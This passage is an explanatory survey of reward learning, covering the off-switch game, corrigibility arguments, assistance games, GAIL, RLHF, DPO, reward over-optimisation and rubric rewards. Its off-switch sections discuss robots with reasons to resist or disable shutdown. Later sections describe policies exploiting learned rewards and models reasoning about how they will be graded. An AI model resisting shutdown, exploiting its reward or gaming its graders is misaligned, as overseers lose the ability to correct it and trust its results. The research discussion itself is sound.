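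Suppose a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes a larger batch. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

An expert makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. A robot that sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, takes the mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. This is a poor choice if $\theta$ is really 0.49, because the person values both items almost equally and would rather have 50 of each. They can get that result by making one of each:

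| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making staples is worth $92(1 - \theta)$ in total and making one of each is worth 51, so the person should switch from staples to one of each once $\theta$ reaches 41/92, about 0.446. By the same reasoning, they should switch to paperclips above 51/92, about 0.554. An expert who ignores the robot makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

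The benefit is small here because most people in this example have a clear preference, which the expert's choice already reveals. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3. But the example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour.

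### Teaching on a grid

They tested this in simulation on a grid, where the reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. A program played the human and steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then started again from a random cell, inferred the reward with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method, and planned to maximize it.

One version of the program simply collected as much reward as it could during the demonstration. The other chose its path $\tau$ by a rule that also takes account of what the robot will infer:

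$$\tau = \arg\max_{\tau} \; \phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta \,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward along the path. In the second, $\phi_\theta$ is the mix of features the robot would expect from someone with preferences $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much the demonstrator cares about matching that mix.

In one example the grid had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The teaching program visited both. Across 500 random rewards for each number of features, the teaching program did better than the expert on all three measures. The robot lost less reward in deployment, its estimated weights were closer to the true ones, and the behaviour it predicted from them was closer to the behaviour predicted from the true weights.

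In a second test, the robot learned best from the teaching program when it assumed the human was somewhat noisy. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that have the same best path.

These results show that teaching helps when the teacher knows how the robot learns. No people took part, so the results don't show that people would teach this way.

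### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

In the deployment phase, a robot that is unsure about the reward acts as if it were certain that the reward is the mean of its belief. Uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it can still learn something. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied what this means for a robot that a human can switch off.

The robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to the human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan immediately. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the human knows the plan's worth and chooses well, waiting is worth 8 on average, because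 the human stops the plan only when it is bad.

In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = E\left[\pi^H(U)\, U\right] - \max\left\{E[U],\, 0\right\}$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. The robot doesn't need an instinct for obedience. It leaves the switch alone because the human's decision tells it something about its own objective.

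This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more confident. The next table uses the same two possible outcomes, with the simplifying assumption that the human makes the wrong decision equally often in both cases.

| Chance the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
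| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

People would sometimes want this. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not have an off switch the toddler can use, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In a simulation with many customers, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more plans to choose from.

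Later work found that the argument also depends on what each side can observe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may have reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and both want the same thing. When each has information the other lacks, the human may refuse a plan they would have approved if they had seen what the robot saw. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative IRL agent accepts shutdown when it should, under certain conditions, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed.

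### What if the robot becomes sure of the wrong thing?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. People need the off switch most when the programmers have made a mistake, so the same mistake should not disable it. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey as long as one small, verified part of the program is correct, instead of relying on the whole set of rewards and their probabilities.

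Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes a more general objection. Suppose a robot has narrowed the human's goal to two equally likely candidates, and serving one does nothing for the other. If it guesses, it achieves 50 out of 100 on average. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve, say, 70. Shutting down is better than guessing, but the robot could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 100. It can foresee this from the beginning, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose game makes the human's decision the only source of information, had already warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

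If one of the two candidates is the true goal, people get what they want in the end, but the danger is that neither is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to keep people around only until it learns the colour.

Russell replied there that an AI could become so certain of something so bad only if its designers had given zero probability to everything that people really want. If they start it with a broad range of possibilities, it will act cautiously, observe, and ask permission before doing anything that might cause harm. He added that a small gap in the range needn't be a disaster. If the AI's best candidate gives people 99.9 per cent of what the true goal would, they are probably still much better off than they would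 be through their own efforts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered that the AI stops deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule we currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. If somebody found the right rule, the AI would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off.

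They disagree mainly about whether an AI's model of what people want could be wrong in a way that further evidence would never correct. The research on human mistakes suggests that it could. A program that considers many possible goals can still misjudge what people want if its model of their mistakes is wrong, as Steinhardt and Evans's program did with the procrastinator, and a robot might misread a press of the off switch in the same way. For Russell's reply to work, the AI must therefore consider a broad range of mistake models as well as a broad range of goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't then separate the goals from the mistakes. Uncertainty does give an AI a reason to accept correction, but only for errors that its designers allowed for.

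### From small games to Minecraft

Researchers now call this wider family of models assistance games, and cooperative IRL is the simplest case. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool. In Hadfield-Menell's view, building existing systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce the risk from advanced AI, because the available methods could not track uncertainty well enough. Until then, researchers had mostly solved games with at most about ten possible goals.

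*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger problem. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from one of more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, and the assistant cannot see which one. The shared reward rises by 1 whenever either player correctly places or removes a block, and falls by 1 whenever either does so wrongly. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, probably because its early guesses were mostly wrong and reduced its reward.

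AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. Its neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next actions, and the search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next move. The program still infers a goal and plans for it, but it repeats both steps after every move, and its planning accounts for the remaining uncertainty. Once trained, it did just as well without the search, choosing each move directly from the network.

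Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants they trained the way companies often train language models. The table shows the results with a simulated person, who completed about 90 per cent of the house in every case.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Trained to predict what people do | 240 | 2% |
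| Then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They especially liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if the assistant had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

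The assistant also needed a realistic model of people. Simulated builders that only maximised the reward predicted real people's actions badly and worked far too fast. One finished 97 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. The best model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but the goals were all of one kind. During training, the program could check its guesses against thousands of known blueprints, and there is no comparable set of known answers for human values. The simulated person was also fixed, so the training didn't include the deliberate teaching that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had wanted to allow for. The comparison left out training on human ratings, which companies also use for language models, because single moves,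 such as a step to the left, are hard to rate.

Two theoretical results from 2026 show how hard it still is to compute good strategies. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves some games exactly and quickly enough for a robot to use, but only when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play the same game many times while the human's preferences change. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Their algorithms run efficiently and, over time, earn on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in complexity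 theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, and the assistant sees the reward after each round, which makes its task easier than in the original game.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that receive ambiguous requests. In its method, REVOIR, the model generates several guesses at what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions. Like the sandwich drone that phoned its customer, it asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

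On cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, which asked about five times as many. In a question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when users could correct a wrong answer, while the other methods asked more. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they were given more time to reason, apparently because they used it to improve their answers.

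Language models simulated the users in both tests, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead. It also can't yet mix questions freely with actions. In the cooking test, it had to ask all its questions before it started work, so learning and deployment were again separate phases.

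## Can the reward be skipped, and what do language models do?

The assistants in the last section have to estimate what a person wants because their job is different from the person's. A machine that only has to imitate an expert might not need this estimate.

### Matching how often the expert acts

Ho and Ermon (2016) pointed out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the policies they produce. They asked why a learner should then recover a reward at all, since many of these algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

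Their answer starts from a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

For the corridor expert who starts in cell 1, this is 1, 0.9 and 8.1 for going right in the three cells, and 0 for going left in any of them. These numbers are feature expectations with one feature for each state-action pair, and they determine what the policy does in every state it visits.

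Suppose the reward can be any number for each state-action pair, and the planner gets a bonus for randomising, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Step 1 raises the reward of pairs that the expert produces more often than the learner, and lowers the reward of pairs that the expert produces less often. The rewards stop changing only when the expert's and learner's occupancy measures match, so planning for the final reward gives back the expert's policy.

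Ho and Ermon proved a more general result, in which the designer favours some rewards over others by means of a penalty $\psi$. In the formula, IRL$_\psi$ is step 1 with this penalty, and RL is step 2:

$$\text{RL}\left(\text{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)\right) = \arg\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E})$$

Here $H$ is the randomness bonus, and $\psi^*$, which comes from the penalty, measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. The right-hand side contains no reward. A penalty used to choose between rewards, such as the λ penalty from the 2000 paper, now determines how to measure the difference between two ways of behaving. If the designer allows only weighted sums of a few features as rewards, this measure becomes the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces.

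Exact matching would work badly with few recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every state that happens to be missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that leads to a contest between the policy and a classifier $D$:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_\pi\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + E_{\pi_E}\left[\log(1 - D(s,a))\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

$D(s,a)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The algorithm runs the current policy, improves the classifier a little, then changes the policy a little so that it produces more pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. The method is named after generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images in the same way. It also puts into practice Christiano's description of the 2004 method as a search for behaviour that a classifier wrongly labels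 as the expert's.

$-\log D$ acts as a useful reward only during training. The best possible classifier outputs $\rho_\pi / (\rho_\pi + \rho_{\pi_E})$. If the corridor learner begins with "always left", this output is 1 for going left in cell 1, which gives a reward of 0, and close to 0 for going right, which gives a large reward. Once the learner has copied the expert, the output is 1/2 for every state-action pair that occurs, so the reward is constant and a planner can't use it to choose between actions. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore does not fully class the method as IRL, even though Ho and Ermon derived it from IRL.

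They tested it on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid robot move. The experts were programs that had learned from each task's true reward, and each recording contained about 50 steps. On most of the harder tasks, the learner almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. On the humanoid task it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent. On a task with a four-legged robot, versions of the 2004 and 2007 apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions. Cloning needed fewer recordings only on the task of reaching for a target.

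The method needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Someone who only wants the expert's behaviour in the same environment loses nothing by dropping the reward. But if the controls change or a new wall goes up, they have no reward to use in planning new behaviour.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

Imitation and IRL both need somebody who can do the task. Nobody can show a one-legged simulated robot how to do a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour. Three processes run at the same time:

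1. The policy acts in the environment and learns, by reinforcement learning, to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the comparisons made so far.

The model adds up its predicted rewards $\hat r$ over each clip, and the difference between the totals determines how likely the person is to prefer clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$:

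$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}}$$

Training then minimises the comparison loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

where $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 1/2 for a tie, and $\mu_2$ is $1 - \mu_1$. The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice.

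This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Ziebart and colleagues' formula for paths reduces to it when there are only two paths. Both formulas contain a mistake model. This one assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the clip with the higher reward. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

Comparisons can distinguish between rewards that fit the same demonstrations, such as (0.8, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) for the corridor expert. If we ask the expert to compare a moment in cell 1 with a moment in cell 2, the formula predicts that they will choose cell 1 about 69 per cent of the time under the first reward and 27 per cent under the second. About twenty such comparisons would usually be enough to tell the two rewards apart. Comparing clips also requires no planning, so a habit of procrastinating does not distort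 the evidence, although a mistaken opinion about a clip still does.

The experiments needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds over most comparisons. On eight simulated robot tasks, the method nearly matched a program that learned from the true reward after 700 comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons computed from the true reward, it did slightly better than that program, perhaps because the learned reward function gave more reward along the way. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons each, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some games but couldn't finish the first level of Q*bert, possibly because the short clips were confusing. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

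The 2004 algorithm also alternated between fitting a reward and planning for it, but it compared each new policy with the same recordings, whereas here a person judges new behaviour as it appears. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the program sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative IRL, in which the human takes part only by stating preferences.

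A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed this as a general approach to making AI act as its user intends. The approach, which they called reward modelling, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They described IRL as reward modelling in which the feedback is behaviour, and repeated the criticisms that behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous and that demonstrating a task can be an inefficient way to communicate what one wants.

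The proposal rests on two assumptions: that a machine can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If the second is true, people can train machines to do things they can't do themselves, which imitation rarely allows. For tasks that are hard even to evaluate, such as writing a fantasy novel, Leike and colleagues suggested training other models to help the user, for instance by summarising the plot. They left open whether errors would build up from one model to the next.

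They also saw a practical benefit in keeping the reward separate, because people can test it without testing the policy. Across nine Atari games, the learned reward tracked the true score well in some, such as Beamrider, but poorly in others, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Designers who find a good reward model can also use it later to train a more capable learner.

### Solving for the reward

Researchers then applied this approach to language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, so the transitions are certain and known. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, which is behavioural cloning.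 People then choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each whole answer a score. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise

$$E\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model from the first stage. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any that people compared, where the reward model is unreliable. It could also end up giving a single high-scoring answer every time.

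Learning often uses a fixed batch of comparisons, in which case this method is closer to "recover, then plan" than the experiments of 2017 were. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to combine the two steps. They began with the known solution to the problem above:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

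$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the comparison loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L(\pi) = -E\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

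Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss by ordinary supervised learning. It raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, making larger changes for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to produce answers during training.

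Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The old model gives A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, and people prefer A three times out of four. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is higher than B's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The best policy gives A 43 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 69 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it almost never gives B, although a quarter of the judgements favoured B. DPO reaches these percentages without computing the reward first.

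DPO still contains a reward implicitly, as $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is the policy rewritten as a reward, like the list of fines in the corridor, which failed when the wiring changed. That problem doesn't arise while a language model only writes text, because choosing a token always adds that token to the text. DPO also leaves one ambiguity unresolved, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither people's predicted choices nor the best policy.

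Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries of online forum posts with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. In a direct comparison, human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 compared summaries of news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's beat the human ones 36 per cent of the time and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time.

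### Why does the detour help?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observed that the most capable models were almost always still trained with a reward model, and that two-stage training usually outperformed one-stage training in head-to-head tests. This is surprising because a reward model is trained only on people's preference comparisons, so passing that data through it can lose information about their preferences but can't add any.

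Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes lead to the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions. Developers come close to meeting the second condition because they often build a reward model by copying the language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score.

They then looked for the difference in practice by training models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. For the one-stage method, they trained a model on human comparisons with DPO. For the two-stage method, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries with the highest and lowest scores. Both methods used the same starting model, optimiser and number of training steps. The two-stage method still won by 10 to 12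 percentage points, as judged by the language model GPT-4o. A second round of training with the reward model also improved a model that had already finished DPO, without new human judgements.

They considered several explanations and found evidence against most of them:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model's own new summaries carry extra information | The reward model labels them, so they add no human judgements |
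| One-stage training fails to keep the model close to its starting point | The gap remained when both methods used the same penalty |
| The extra summaries make the search easier | Nearly tripling the training data with more prompts hardly helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | A round with the reward model still improved a DPO model when all the data came from a single model |
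| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar summaries | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, so this leaves the cause unexplained |

Their own explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. The comparisons can teach a network a fairly simple rule for scoring summaries, but they are not enough to teach it directly which token to write in every situation. The second stage then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple scoring rule, a much smaller set than all policies. In a maze, for example, comparisons can teach the reward by showing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without going through walls, but to teach the policy they would have to show which way to turn in every cell.

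If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when scoring is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first shortened the task to two-word summaries, which removes most of the planning from writing, and the second stage helped by only about one percentage point. They then returned to longer summaries but scored them by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human summary. A program that could do this scoring would need to know the human summaries, so it could also write them by copying. The second stage gave no improvement in this test. In the original task, a reward model much smaller than the language model worked almost as well as one of the same size, which also suggests that the scoring rule is simple.

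Swamy and colleagues trace their explanation to Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is simpler than a policy. In 2000 the reward was simpler partly because a designer had chosen a few features. A modern reward model can have as many parameters as the policy, so any simplicity must be in the rule it learns. The experiments support the old argument in this narrower form, for one kind of task and fairly small models. They do not show that the learned rule is the one people use, or that it would still work under new conditions.

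### Pushing a learned reward too far

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like the examples it learned from, and planning leads to behaviour less like those examples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which further increases in the learned reward lower the true reward. Leike and colleagues give an example from Atari in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new program on it. The predicted score kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

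Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have taken too many labels, so one reward model played the part of the human judges. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised language models for those, and checked the results against the original "gold" model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

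$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and the amount of data. (This $\beta$ is not the one in DPO.) The score rises to a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, until all the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

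Skipping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting the training for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. With or without a separate reward model, the policy still depends on the information in a limited number of comparisons.

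### Using a learned reward again

If a reward defines the task, it should also be usable for training a new program. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model alongside one program, as in the 2017 method, then froze the reward and used it to train a new program from scratch. They kept the environment the same, which made this an easier test than moving to a new one.

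McKinney and colleagues trained programs to make a simulated two-legged robot run. They varied how much the first program practised, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice the first program ran better, but programs that later learned from its reward ran worse. This is probably because a skilled runner produces only clips of good running, so the reward model learns to tell good running from very good running but has few examples to help it score a beginner's falls.

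A second experiment used two rooms joined by a small doorway, with a reward for staying in the inside room. The first program seldom left that room, so the reward model had little data about the other one and sometimes gave squares there a very high reward by mistake. Some new programs headed for those squares and earned almost nothing under the true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new program then did at least as well as the first. The first program's performance hardly changed, so watching it would not have revealed the fault.

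McKinney and colleagues conclude that if a learned reward can guide only the program it was trained alongside, the method is a way of learning a policy. In this respect it resembles the 2004 algorithm, whose weights guided the next round of planning but did not have to match the expert's. Their experiments were small simulations with artificial judgements, and the effect of extra practice did not clearly appear in the simplest ones.

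### Where rewards come from in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits the company's work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Whether such training fits the two-step description also depends on where the rewards come from. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning for language models, which the table compares with DPO.

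| Method | Source of the reward | Steps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | a model fitted to people's judgements | learning a reward and planning for it |
| Verifiable rewards | a program that checks the answer | planning only |
| Rubrics | a language model that marks the answer against written criteria | planning, for a reward that somebody wrote in words |
| DPO | no separate reward | a single step |

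According to *PaperGym* (2026), training with verifiable rewards has become the dominant way to improve reasoning after pre-training. A program scores the model's output by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model produce a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. This is planning in the sense used in the 2004 work, but the reward is clear from the start, as in chess, rather than inferred from anyone's behaviour.

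Most writing has no answer key. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains a model to grade essays and give feedback on them, argues that simple checks are too coarse for this, while human preferences are subjective and can lead a model to exploit the reward. It uses a rubric instead:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. This is a weighted sum of features, as in 2000, but the weights are now part of the rubric rather than inferred from an expert. Language models have made this easier, because they can judge features that nobody could program, such as whether a paragraph supports its claim. The quality of the reward is then limited by how well the model judges those features.

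Designers therefore again have to choose weights, a difficulty Abbeel and Ng hoped to avoid by learning from demonstrations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models to research a question and write a report, gives the rubric half of the total weight, format and citations a fifth each, and the use of search a tenth. With full marks for the rest, a report that scores 0.8 on the rubric and 0.5 on citations gets 0.8 in total, and so does one that scores 0.6 on the rubric and 1 on citations. The designer has to decide whether these reports are equally good. Designers who use a programmed check still have to make such decisions, since they may also want to reward style, consistency or shorter answers.

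Developers can combine these sources. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used programmed checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. PaperGym's method also includes a form of imitation. One copy of the model is given the rubric and acts as a teacher, and another copy learns to match the teacher's choice of tokens without the rubric.

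The description "learn a reward, then optimise it" therefore fits one part of language model training. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict human-written text, and fine-tuning on good answers are both closer to behavioural cloning. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and its reward may be learned, programmed or written in words. After training, the model usually answers users from its policy alone. Unlike the robot in cooperative IRL, it has no separate estimate of their reward to update, although it can still ask them questions.

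Some developers also write down the values they want a model to have. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to "Claude's constitution", a text that sets out how the model should behave. Early advocates of value learning considered it impossible to write down such a standard completely. But the constitution can leave far more to interpretation than a utility function could, because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing.

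A model that understands such a text can also reason about how its trainers will score it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. The planners of 2000 and 2004 could not do this because they received the reward as a list of numbers and had no information about the people who supplied it.
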